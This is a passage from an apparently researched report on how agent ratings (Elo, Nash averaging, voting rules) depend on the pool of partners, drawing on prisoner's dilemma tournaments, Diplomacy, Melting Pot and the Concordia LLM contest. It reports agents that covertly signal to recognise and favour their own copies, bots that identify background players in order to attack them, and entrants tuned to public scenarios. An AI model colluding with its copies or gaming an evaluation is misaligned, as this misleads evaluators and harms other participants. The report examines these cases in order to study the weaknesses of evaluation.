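An agent's score depends on its partners, so adding or removing agents can reorder the ones already in the pool. In the PD pool, for example, Always Defect has the highest plain average when self-play counts. Suppose someone adds Grim Trigger, which cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for the rest of the match. With these partners, it makes the same moves as Tit for Tat, so it is a clone of that agent in this pool.

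| Average points | Original pool | With Grim Trigger | With Grim Trigger, self-play left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 20 | 22.5 | 20 |
| Always Defect | 24.67 | 22 | 26 |
| Tit for Tat | 23 | 24.75 | 23 |
| Grim Trigger | – | 24.75 | 23 |

Always Defect falls from first place to last, although no agent has changed its behaviour. Each cooperator scores another 30 points in its match against the newcomer, while Always Defect scores only 14.

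Self-play also affects the ranking, as the last column shows. Leaving it out removes a 30-point match from Tit for Tat's score and a 10-point match from Always Defect's, which puts Always Defect back in front. If k agents play like Tit for Tat, they lead Always Defect when 16k > 21 with self-play and when 16k > 41 without it, so they need at least two agents with self-play and three without.

Adding a second copy of B to the convention pool turns A's half-point lead into a 6.67 to 4.67 lead for B. If a share x of the pool follows A's convention, A averages 2 + 8x and B averages 9 − 7x, so A leads only if x is above 7/15. Near that threshold, the ranking mostly reflects how many agents of each kind the pool happens to contain.

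Elo has the same weakness, because in a full round-robin it ranks agents by average win rate. In the earlier example without a cycle, Elo ranked player 2 first although player 1 beat it 55% of the time. If the pool contains eight identical versions of player 2, player 1 moves ahead of them, with 4.95 expected wins in nine matches compared with 4.90 for each version of player 2.

Adding copies of an agent can also make Elo's predictions less accurate without changing the ranking. In their work on voting, Lanctot and colleagues describe three agents in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time, because nearly all of A's and C's matches are against B and those results are close to even. As the number of copies grows, the prediction approaches 57%, the figure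 Elo would give from A's and C's results against B alone.

### What clone invariance cures

Nash averaging and deviation ratings stay the same when an exact copy of an agent is added, apart from the exception for Nash averaging described earlier. Neither Grim Trigger nor a second B would change them. But instead of exact copies, developers usually submit new versions with a changed prompt or a few more days of training, and clone invariance doesn't guarantee that adding a new version will leave the ratings unchanged.

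The agent that copies Tit for Tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth is a near-copy of this kind. Call it Late Defector. It earns 32 points with Always Cooperate or Tit for Tat, 28 with its own copy and 9 with Always Defect. These are the deviation ratings in the PD pool with each possible newcomer:

| Deviation rating | Original pool | With Grim Trigger | With Late Defector |
|---|---|---|---|
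| Always Defect | −3.32 | −3.32 | −2.68 |
| Tit for Tat | −3.32 | −3.32 | −3.68 |
| Always Cooperate | −6.04 | −6.04 | −6.36 |
| Newcomer | – | −3.32 | −2.68 |

Tit for Tat drops from joint first to third when the pool includes Late Defector, which differs from it in a single move. In the strictest equilibrium, two Late Defectors now replace the two Tit for Tat players. The two Late Defectors meet with probability 19/47, and Always Defect meets Always Cooperate the rest of the time. Committing to Tit for Tat against this mix earns exactly one point less than committing to Late Defector.

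A change like this isn't necessarily a fault. Late Defector earns more than Tit for Tat with most of these partners, and a method that ignored every new agent would be useless. But the change means that a rating describes an agent's place in one particular pool, even when the method is immune to copies.

Missing partners are a harder problem. When Always Defect is left out of the pool, Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate both earn 30 points in every match, so no method could detect from the table that Always Cooperate is easy to exploit. The convention pool has the same problem because it doesn't include the human proxy.

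Clone invariance can also remove information that an analyst wants. If nine in ten of the partners an agent will meet follow B's convention, its average score over a pool with that mix is a good estimate of how it will do, because the copies reflect how common each kind of partner is. However, most pools contain whatever agents researchers had available or entrants chose to submit, so their mix may not match the partners an agent will meet.

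### Entrants that help one another

Entrants can also exploit the pool deliberately. In 2004, researchers held a new repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament to mark the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work. Each player met every other player, and a small share of moves went wrong at random, so a player might defect by accident. Researchers could enter more than one player. The University of Southampton (2004) announced that its team had won with agents that colluded instead of competing.

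In *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) describe how their team's players recognised and helped one another. Each player opened with a prearranged series of moves that served as a code word, chosen so that teammates could usually recognise it even if noise changed a move. Two ordinary members who recognised each other cooperated for the rest of the match. A member who recognised the team's leader kept cooperating while the leader defected, which gave the leader 5 points a round. Members defected against everyone else.

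The winner, a leader that played Tit for Tat against strangers, scored 13% more than the second-placed competitor. *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2004 news report, attributes 60 of the 223 entries to Southampton, but Rogers and colleagues describe four teams of 28 players, or 112 in all, which would be half of the field.

In simulated tournaments with 18 standard strategies and moves that went wrong one time in ten, a leader with four helpers averaged 2.57 points a round, compared with 2.10 for an ordinary Tit for Tat player. Both treated strangers in much the same way, so the leader's 22% advantage came mainly from its helpers. The helpers earned about 2.29 points each, more than any outsider. Accidental defections kept setting off retaliation among ordinary reciprocators, while teammates that had recognised each other ignored them.

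Changing the format did not solve the problem. In one variant, the organiser repeated the tournament and each time removed the player with the lowest total so far. Outsiders dropped out before the self-sacrificing helpers that this should have removed, so the team became a larger share of the pool. Teams of three or more won every time. The organisers of the 2005 tournament limited each institution to 20 players. By then more researchers were entering teams, and representatives of different teams took three of the top four places in the version without errors. Southampton won the version with errors by 5%.

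A small version in the PD pool suggests that clone invariance would only partly have prevented this. The version adds two agents, Leader and Helper. Leader plays Tit for Tat with everyone except Helper, while Helper cooperates with Leader and its own copies and defects against everyone else. For simplicity, they recognise each other without an opening code, and Leader beats Helper 50–0.

| Average points | PD pool with Leader | PD pool with Leader and Helper |
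|---|---|---|
| Leader | 24.75 | 29.8 |
| Tit for Tat | 24.75 | 21.6 |
| Helper | – | 20.8 |
| Always Defect | 22 | 19.6 |
| Always Cooperate | 22.5 | 18 |

Leader gets the same results as Tit for Tat until Helper joins the pool, and then it leads by more than 8 points. Without Helper, Nash averaging on margins rates both Leader and Tit for Tat at −5. With Helper, the most even mix that no agent beats on average is 10/11 Always Defect and 1/11 Helper. Against this mix, Leader's large win over Helper exactly offsets its small loss to Always Defect, so its rating rises to 0 and it ties for first place.

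Further copies of Helper would change nothing, so clone invariance does remove the benefit of entering 27 helpers instead of one. But one is enough here. (The tie also depends on choosing the most even mix. Always Defect alone is unbeatable too, and using it as the standard would leave Leader at −5.)

### Diplomacy: the same agent among different neighbours

An agent can do well among its own kind without any plan to collude. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, without any records of human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it beat top human players with an average score of 78% after an adjustment to reduce the role of luck. They then trained it for the full seven-player game. (In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and can signal only through their moves.)

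To test how agents fit in with others, Bakhtin and colleagues put one agent in a game with six copies of another. A player's score depends on how much territory it holds at the end. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each, so the entries for agents playing among their own copies are 14.3%. DipNet learned to imitate human games, and SearchBot adds a search for better moves to a model trained on human games. HumanDNVI-NPU also started from human games but improved by self-play.

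| Score of one ↓ among six → | DipNet | SearchBot | HumanDNVI-NPU | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 14.3% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | 14.3% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 45.6% | 36.3% | 14.3% | 3.2% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | 2.2% | 14.3% |

Each column is a pool that an evaluator could have chosen. DORA ranks first against copies of itself, second against copies of HumanDNVI-NPU, and third in the two columns with the other human-trained bots. SearchBot ranks above HumanDNVI-NPU when the other six seats hold DipNet, and below it in the other three columns.

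One SearchBot among six DORAs scores 1.1%, which makes DORA look far superior, but one DORA among six SearchBots scores only 11.0%, a little less than an equal share. SearchBot's older network design doesn't explain its low score, because a version retrained with a newer design scored only 0.5% among DORAs.

Bakhtin and colleagues think that the agents settled into different equilibria. In Diplomacy, an order to support an ally's attack works only if it exactly matches the ally's order to attack. Two allies may have several equally good plans but gain nothing if each follows a different one. The convention pool showed the same problem in a much smaller game. A second training run of DORA, which used the same method with a different random starting point, supports this explanation. A single agent from one run scored only 3.2% or 7.5% against six from the other, depending on which run it came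 from.

A high score among DORAs is therefore weak evidence of how DORA would do with people. These experiments tested the seven-player agent only with bots, although three of those bots had learned from human games. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* (2022) describes how to reduce this mismatch by penalising an agent for departing from a model of human play. Such agents predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation did and were substantially stronger.

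### Melting Pot: the same partners for every candidate

If the evaluator tests every candidate with the same preselected partners, candidates can no longer change one another's raw scores. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues built a test suite on this principle in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). It has 21 game worlds, called substrates, which range from pure conflict to pure common interest. In one of them, players eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. Each of the suite's more than 80 test scenarios combines a substrate with a fixed background population of bots. Candidates may train on the substrates but never with the background bots.

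The suite also varies the number of copies of the candidate. In resident mode, these copies outnumber the background bots, and in visitor mode they are the minority. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a carmaker not knowing whether its self-driving cars will be rare or common on the road. In a third mode, every player is a copy of the candidate, to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

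*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a later version of the suite, keeps the emphasis on unfamiliar partners. In the first results for two of the coordination games, some agents trained to maximise the group's total reward did about as well in self-play as agents trained on their own reward. In the test scenarios they scored much closer to random play. They had practised only with other cooperators, so defectors could exploit them.

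Leibo and colleagues' main score is the average reward of the tested agents, excluding the background bots. They also measured the bots' rewards in visitor scenarios that were not zero-sum. On average, the bots received more reward alongside agents trained for the group's reward than alongside the self-interested versions, although the agents trained for the group's reward scored worse overall on the main measure. A fixed set of partners makes scores comparable, but the evaluator still has to decide whose reward to count.

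*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition based on the suite. The competition used four substrates, and the 23 teams that reached the final stage were tested on 51 scenarios they had not seen. Eight teams beat the best existing baseline. The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but they ranked teams only by the reward of their own agents. They chose scenarios in which agents could do well for themselves while helping everyone, though such scenarios don't rule out doing well at the others' expense.

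Some teams found ways to do that. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the hard-coded agents of Team Marlshmallows. In a game about claiming territory, they opened by turning and firing a harmless beam in a set pattern. Any neighbour that didn't do the same had to be a background bot, and the agents then tried to attack the bots and take over their walls. Another team tried to make its agents turn an unusual colour so they could recognise one another. Southampton's trick still works with fixed partners, because most scenarios contain several copies of the tested agent.

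Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the contest's results. They labelled each scenario with the cooperative abilities it seemed to require and used a statistical model to estimate how much of each ability every entry had. The top entries tended to be those that scored well where no such ability was needed, and some lower-ranked entries had stronger cooperative abilities. They also note that the winner used hard-coded rules tailored to individual substrates. Their estimates depend on the quality of the labels, which they say need improvement, but the finding fits what the teams wrote about their own agents.

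### The Concordia Contest

The LLM contest mentioned at the start of the report took over Melting Pot's approach. Smith and colleagues received final entries from 25 teams. Each team wrote the prompts, memory and other code around the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so no team could win by using a stronger model. (It was a small model even in 2024, so the scores say little about what current LLMs can do.)

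The agents acted by writing plain English in five settings:

- friends choosing a pub
- merchants haggling over fruit
- workers deciding whether to strike
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- a reality show built around games such as the prisoner's dilemma

Another program, the game master, decided what happened as a result. As in Melting Pot, agents played in both resident and visitor modes, alongside background players that the organisers had written and kept hidden. No people played.

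The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five entries did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Scores were lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation or following conventions. Several participants said their agents had done much better in the development phase, which suggests that they had tuned the agents to the public scenarios.

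The organisers calculated Elo from pairwise wins and losses. In the first round, the entrants played with background players instead of one another, so a win presumably meant scoring higher than another entrant in the same scenario. MegaMind, which chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, came first with a rating of 1588. Cgcal, which was designed to look for common ground while considering its own profit, came fourth with 1564. The 24-point gap implies that MegaMind would beat cgcal 53% of the time.

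The best agents then played one another in a final. The paper gives the number of finalists as five in some places and six in others. The results list six agents, apparently the top five entries plus the baseline, which had ranked 16th. This time cgcal won with a rating of 1561, and MegaMind came last with 1433, behind the baseline. The predicted chance that MegaMind would beat cgcal fell from 53% to 32%.

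Part of this reversal could be chance, because only 26 points separated the top five in the first round. But the partners also changed, from the organisers' background players to other strong entries. The paper doesn't separate these explanations. Measuring how much each contributed would take repeated finals with the original background players in some of the seats.

At least two entrants tried to recognise their own side. One was designed to detect clones and cooperate with them, and another looked for colluders and changed its strategy when it found some. They finished 20th and 23rd, although the same idea had won the 2004 tournament.

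### Voting rules as a check on Elo

Because Elo has weaknesses, Smith and colleagues also ranked the agents with three voting rules. Copeland's method counts how many rivals an agent beats head to head. Ranked Pairs accepts head-to-head results one at a time, starting with the most lopsided, and skips any that would complete a cycle. Iterative maximal lotteries gives the top places to the agents in the unbeatable mix, then repeats the process with the rest. The table shows where each method placed the six finalists in the first round, along with their Elo places in the final. An equals sign marks a tie.

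| Agent | Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Final (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 6 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4 |
| cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 1 |
| Loss aversion agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 16 | 15= | 14= | 14 | 5 |

The four methods in the table rank cgcal anywhere from second to eighth, and a fifth, experimental method ranked it 13th. An analyst who saw this spread would at least have known that cgcal's place was uncertain. But all four methods rank MegaMind first or joint first, and that agreement would have given the analyst false confidence about the final. The methods combined the same first-round results in different ways, and those results contained no information about how MegaMind would do with the other finalists.

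In the final, the voting rules and Elo both ranked cgcal first, fluffyagent second and the loss aversion agent third. The voting rules put MegaMind fourth and the baseline last, so MegaMind's finish below the baseline depends on using Elo.

Voting rules also differ in how they handle copies of an agent. According to Lanctot and colleagues, Ranked Pairs and maximal lotteries are clone-proof, but Copeland's method isn't. This protection doesn't extend to repeated tasks or matches, which act as voters in their framework and count each time. Lanctot and colleagues see this as an advantage because it lets the evaluator decide how much weight each task gets.

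But when agents serve as one another's partners, a new copy is both a candidate and a voter. In the convention pool, A as a partner ranks A above B, and B as a partner ranks B above A, so the vote is tied. If a second copy of B is added, candidate B wins two votes to one, even under a clone-proof rule.

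## Mixed-motive games: do agents that beat others make good partners?

An agent can finish first in a prisoner's dilemma tournament without winning a match. In Robert Axelrod's first tournament, in 1979, 14 entries played 200-round matches with the same payoffs as the PD pool. Each entry played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit for Tat came first with an average of 504 points per match; constant mutual cooperation would have earned 600. As in the PD pool, Tit for Tat never finished a match ahead of its partner.

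*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) ranked the same programs by matches won, and Tit for Tat came last. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.10, where −1 means opposite orders and 1 means identical ones. In the 2004 tournament that Southampton's team won, the correlation was −0.45.

The 1979 scores also show how each program's partners did. The table gives results for six of the programs, most of them named after their authors. The last column shows what Tit for Tat earned with each one, as an example of a partner that returns both cooperation and defection.

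| Program | Own average | Matches won (out of 14) | Partners' average | Tit for Tat's score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 504 | 0 | 506 | 600 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 | 11 | 454 | 595 |
| Nydegger | 486 | 1 | 514 | 600 |
| Feld | 328 | 10 | 288 | 280 |
| Joss | 304 | 12 | 287 | 225 |
| Random | 276 | 1 | 524 | 441 |

Joss mostly copied its partner's last move but occasionally defected unprovoked. It won the most matches, and partners scored less with it than with any other program. (Rapoport and colleagues credit Feld with the most wins, but in the scores they reprint, Joss won 12 matches and Feld won 10.) Across all 15 programs in this tournament, those that won more matches tended to be worse partners, with a rank correlation of −0.67 between matches won and partners' average score. A program's own total points were a fair guide to how good a partner it was, with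 a correlation of 0.46.

Two of Tit for Tat's defeats show why wins are a poor guide to whether an agent makes a good partner. It lost to Tideman and Chieruzzi's program by 600 to 595, because that program cooperated for 198 rounds and defected in the last two. It lost to Joss by 230 to 225, because Joss's unprovoked defections set off long runs of retaliation. The margin is 5 points in both matches, so Elo and Nash averaging on margins would score them the same, but Tit for Tat earned 370 more points in the first match.

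Programs scored highest on average when paired with the random program, though mainly by exploiting it. Downing's program, for example, scored 604 points against it, while Tit for Tat scored only 441. A high average score among a program's partners therefore doesn't mean that every partner does well.

Axelrod's second tournament had 63 programs, and Tit for Tat won again. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code to run on modern computers and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won 63% of the repeats, and Otto Borufsen's entry, a more elaborate version of the same idea, won 31%. All the top 15 programs cooperated in at least 80% of their moves, so the programs that scored highest again behaved in ways that benefit their partners.

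Both results depended on which strategies entered. Knight and colleagues found that the original entries were especially favourable to Tit for Tat. Eight programs in the first tournament were "nice" by Axelrod's definition, meaning that they were not the first to defect, except possibly in the last few rounds. Rapoport and colleagues calculate that Tit for Tat would have tied for last place if only those eight had played. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that did well in every kind of tournament.

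### Extortion

Joss won matches but earned little. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered strategies that can do better. These strategies finish ahead of any partner in the long run and make full cooperation the partner's most profitable reply.

Call a player's average payoff per round, minus the 1 point it would get from mutual defection, its surplus. An extortionate strategy keeps its own surplus at a fixed multiple of its partner's, whatever the partner does. Press and Dyson give an example with a multiple of 3. The strategy looks only at the previous round and then cooperates with these probabilities:

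| Previous round | Chance of cooperating next | Change in cooperation | Own surplus − 3 × partner's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The third column is the extortioner's chance of cooperating next, minus 1 if it has just cooperated. In the first row, for example, it is 11/13 − 1 = −4/26. Over a long match these changes must average zero, because an agent's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. Every entry in the last column is 26 times the entry beside it, so the last column also averages zero. The extortioner's average surplus is therefore three times its partner's, however the partner plays.

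A partner that always cooperates earns 1.91 points per round and the extortioner earns 3.73, so their surpluses are 0.91 and 2.73. The partner can't do better, because its surplus rises only if the extortioner's rises three times as much. A higher multiple brings the extortioner closer to its upper limit of 4.33 points, but leaves the partner with barely more than 1 point and little reason to cooperate.

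With a multiple of 1, the same formula can produce Tit for Tat, which keeps both players' long-run averages equal. When Tit for Tat meets the extortioner, the surpluses must be equal and also in a ratio of 3 to 1, so both must be zero. The two players end up defecting and earn 1 point each per round. Two extortioners also end up defecting against each other, so an extortioner gains only when its partner gives in.

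Press and Dyson expected this of a partner that only adjusts its play to raise its own score. A partner that understands what the extortioner is doing can instead refuse, lowering both players' scores, in the hope of better terms.

### How people responded

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested this on 60 biology students. Each student played 60 rounds for money with one of four programs, without being told how long the game would last or whether the other player was a person. Two programs were extortionate and two were generous, with a strong and a mild version of each. A generous program also ties the two payoffs together, but it measures them relative to the payoff for mutual cooperation. If cooperation breaks down, the strongly generous program falls short of that payoff by three times as much as its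 partner.

Against each of the four programs, students would have earned the most by always cooperating. If they had, the extortioners would have earned more than both the generous programs and the students.

| Program | Program's earnings per round | Student's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 19.2 cents | 12.8 cents |
| Strongly generous | 23.7 cents | 28.0 cents |

(The students' figures come from their average total earnings, minus a €10 fee for showing up.)

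The extortioners outscored the students they played, and the generous programs scored lower than their opponents, as the theory predicts. But the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones, because students cooperated with them in 68% of rounds, compared with 34% for the extortioners. Cooperation with generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. With extortioners, it rose from 30% to 40%, which could be due to chance. A third of the students who faced an extortioner never cooperated in the last ten rounds, compared with one in 30 of those who faced a generous program.

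Refusing cost the students money. Against the strong extortioner, a student who cooperated 10% less lost about 1.1 cents per round and cost the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the refusals as punishment. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a wish for equality had affected their decisions.

Two rules from the section on Elo rank these four programs in opposite ways. The extortioners come first if a win means earning more than the partner, but the generous programs come first if it means earning more than another candidate did with the same kind of partner. In this case, the generous programs also left people better off.

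### When extortion paid

In later experiments, extortion was the more profitable strategy under some conditions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, had 256 students play against the same strong versions of the programs. They varied the length of the game (60 or 500 rounds) and whether the students knew they were playing a computer.

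In the long games with students who knew they were playing a program, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous program 2.26. These students' cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. They had time to discover that cooperating earned them more points, and they presumably had less reason to demand fairness from a machine. When students knew but played only 60 rounds, the two programs earned about the same. When students didn't know, the generous program earned more in both the short and long games.

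People often know they are dealing with an AI system, so the long games with informed students may be the closest of the four to how such systems will be used. However, the programs in this experiment only chose between two moves, and people may expect more fairness from an agent that talks to them and makes promises.

The extortioner was a worse partner than the generous program in every condition, including those where it earned more for itself. The fixed relations between the payoffs imply that students in the long, informed games earned about 1.65 points per round with the extortioner and 2.75 with the generous program.

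Extortion can also be profitable when a player has power over their partner. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), one player could regularly replace a partner with someone who was waiting to play, and the replaced partner earned nothing in the meantime. Players who used this power to extort earned 27.1 cents per round, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't. Their partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that people tried to extort in several versions of a social dilemma. They succeeded only where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, and elsewhere their attempts made cooperation collapse.

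The closest parallel to rating agents by margin is an experiment that paid people for out-earning their partners. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had pairs of students play 49 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In some pairs, one student could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than the other. In others, either student could win it, and the remaining pairs had no bonus.

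| | No bonus | Bonus for one player | Bonus for either player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Earnings per round, without the bonus | 23.1 cents | 18.9 cents | 19.0 cents |

When a €10 bonus was on offer, some players behaved much like extortioners. Their partners retaliated by defecting, but these players kept extorting them. They earned less from the game itself than the generous players in pairs without a bonus, but more once the €10 was included.

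Becks and Milinski also asked the students whether they would play with the same partner again, on a scale from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). In the pairs without a bonus, partners rated generous players 2.0 on average. They rated extortioners 5.1 when only the extortioner could win the bonus. When both players could win it, extortioners got a near-neutral 3.5, perhaps because their partners had been trying to do the same. The exact numbers mean little, because each average comes from only 8 to 11 pairs and the researchers identified the generous and extortionate players by how they had played. But the large gap between 2.0 and 5.1 is consistent with people disliking partners who play to finish ahead.

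People may want a representative to be less cooperative than a partner. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), subgroups had to contribute enough between them to reach a common target, and each elected a representative to decide its contributions. Voters favoured representatives who held back and got the other subgroups to make up the difference. Somebody choosing an AI agent to negotiate for them is in the same position as these voters and might reasonably prefer one with a high rating for beating others, though the other party would want a different agent.

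### Partners, rivals and strategies that are both

Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018), in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, sort most of the well-known strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma into two classes:

- A partner strategy earns the full payoff for mutual cooperation when it plays with its own copy. If the other player's defection brings its payoff below that level, the other player gets less than that level too.
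- A rival strategy never earns less than the other player, whoever that is.

Always Defect and the extortioners are rivals. Tit for Tat and Generous Tit for Tat, which forgives some defections at random, are partners if the game is likely to continue for long enough. Always Cooperate is neither, because others can exploit it without penalty.

No strategy can be both a partner and a rival if every round might be the last. A partner strategy has to cooperate from the start, or two copies of it would lose some of the payoff for mutual cooperation. A rival strategy can't be the first to cooperate, because the other player might defect in that round and stay ahead if the game then ended.

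In an endless game with no mistakes, however, Tit for Tat is both. It can fall at most 5 points behind, because after one exploited move it defects until the other player cooperates, which gives the 5 points back. That deficit matters in the ten rounds of the PD pool, where Always Defect beats it 14–9, but in an endless game the deficit per round approaches zero.

Mistakes spoil this because they set off the alternating defections mentioned in the section on α-Rank. With rare mistakes, two Tit for Tat players spend a quarter of the time both cooperating, a quarter both defecting and half alternating, so they average 2.25 points per round instead of 3. A more forgiving strategy would recover sooner, but an opponent could exploit it by defecting on purpose.

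In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2020) searched for "friendly rivals", strategies that recover full cooperation with their own copy after rare mistakes and that no opponent can out-earn in the long run. They considered strategies without random moves. None that remember only one round qualify, and 8 of the 65,536 that remember two rounds do. A supercomputer check of all 18 quintillion strategies that remember three rounds found about 7 trillion, or one in 2.6 million.

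They singled out one that people can easily follow, called CAPRI after its five rules:

1. **C**ooperate after mutual cooperation.
2. **A**ccept punishment after defecting by mistake.
3. **P**unish the other player's defection by defecting once, then cooperate again.
4. **R**ecover from mutual defection if either player cooperates.
5. **I**n all other cases, defect.

Suppose two CAPRI players are cooperating and one defects by accident. In the next round the other player defects and the first one cooperates. Each has now earned 5 points once and 0 points once, so they are even, and both go back to cooperating. The wronged player loses nothing by forgiving, because it forgives only after the score is even. The strategy needs to remember three rounds to follow this exchange. If it remembered fewer, an opponent could use the same recovery rules to exploit it repeatedly.

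In simulated evolution, CAPRI did well in both small and large populations. This is unusual, because small populations tend to favour rivals and large ones tend to favour partners. A high Elo rating therefore doesn't prove that an agent is a bad partner. Neither a friendly rival nor an extortioner falls behind over a long match, so an analyst needs the joint score to tell them apart. Two friendly rivals earn about 3 points each per round, while two extortioners earn 1 each.

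A friendly rival can still exploit people who never retaliate. Murase and Baek looked for strategies that earn more than Always Cooperate when they meet it, to prevent the neutral drift that ends cooperation among Tit for Tat players. CAPRI is one such strategy. If it defects by accident and the other player cooperates anyway, the situation no longer fits any of its first four rules, so it defects again, and it keeps defecting against someone who always cooperates. That person would be much better off with a generous partner.

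### What people look for beyond the score

So far, points or money have mostly stood in for what people want. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, asked people directly. They used Coins, a game in which two players of different colours move around a small room collecting coins of either colour. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Their combined score is highest if each takes only coins of their own colour.

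The researchers trained agents through self-play using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Selfish agents learned only from their own points, while prosocial agents also aimed to do well for the other player. The selfish agents quickly learned to grab every coin, so two of them together earned about zero. The prosocial agents learned more slowly, but they eventually left each other's coins alone and together earned far more. For the tests with people, the researchers also made a clumsy version of each type that made half its moves at random.

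The three studies involved 501 people. In the first, 101 people played twelve one-minute games with the four agents and earned 10 cents per point. After each game they rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the agent was, and after every second game they said which of the last two agents they preferred. The second study repeated this with 99 people and added 2 points to each payoff from a coin, so that nobody could lose points. In the third, 301 people each played one game with one agent and then chose whether to play the next game with it or alone. This choice is better evidence than a stated preference because it determined how they played the next game.

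McKee and colleagues then compared how well different kinds of information predicted people's preferences. The table gives a measure of fit (R²) that is 0 if the information doesn't help and 1 if the prediction is perfect. The third study used a different version of the measure, so its figures can be compared only with one another.

| Prediction based on | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
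| Score in the game | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Which agents the person met | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Ratings of warmth and competence | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

People tended to prefer agents with which they had scored more, so a partner's payoff is worth measuring. But their impressions of the agents predicted their choices better than the score did, and adding those impressions to the score improved the prediction. Warmth accounted for most of the impressions' predictive power. Each extra point of warmth on the five-point scale roughly doubled the odds that a person would prefer the agent or choose to play with it again.

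Competence had no clear effect on the choice in the third study, and in the first two, people slightly preferred agents that seemed less competent. McKee and colleagues had not expected this. One possible explanation is that a skilled selfish agent takes more of the other player's coins. People did prefer the clumsy selfish agent to the skilled one. They preferred both prosocial agents to either selfish agent, and one participant reported feeling "anger and hatred" towards a selfish one.

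A rating based on match results would probably rank the skilled selfish agent first, although people liked it least. McKee and colleagues didn't run such matches between the agents. But a selfish agent takes coins of both colours, and a prosocial agent doesn't take the selfish agent's coins in return, so the selfish agent should usually finish ahead.

The same people rated the agents and stated their preferences, often within a minute or two, so a high warmth rating may partly reflect that they liked the agent. This weakens the comparison between impressions and scores, but not the finding that people preferred prosocial agents, because the researchers decided how each agent behaved. Some people may have liked these agents because they were easy to exploit, although several participants said they felt guilty about taking the agents' coins.

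### Language models

Mixed-motive contests between language models rarely include this kind of judgement. No people played in the Concordia Contest. *Communicate-Predict-Act* (Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein, 2026) compares eight models from 2025 in five games, with no human players or judges. In one game, players share a resource that runs out if they take too much. In another, they form alliances and try to be the last one alive. In each round, the models exchange private messages in pairs, then predict one another's moves, and then act.

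Shoresh and colleagues ran 928 games with two to five players and rated the models with Elo. A model won a comparison if it earned more than another model in the same game, or more than the other model earned in a parallel game (a separate game of the same kind with the same opponents). They added the second comparison because comparing models only within a game can hide the harm done by a "spoiler" that lowers everyone's score, including its own.

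GPT-5 came first with a rating of 1603 and Mistral Small 3 last with 1420. The lowest-rated model still out-earned the highest-rated one about a quarter of the time, which is close to what a 183-point gap predicts. The order also changed between games. Qwen3-235B, second overall, came first in a game about agreeing on a schedule (1645) but third in the game of alliances (1479). The differences between the models were much smaller when they couldn't talk to each other.

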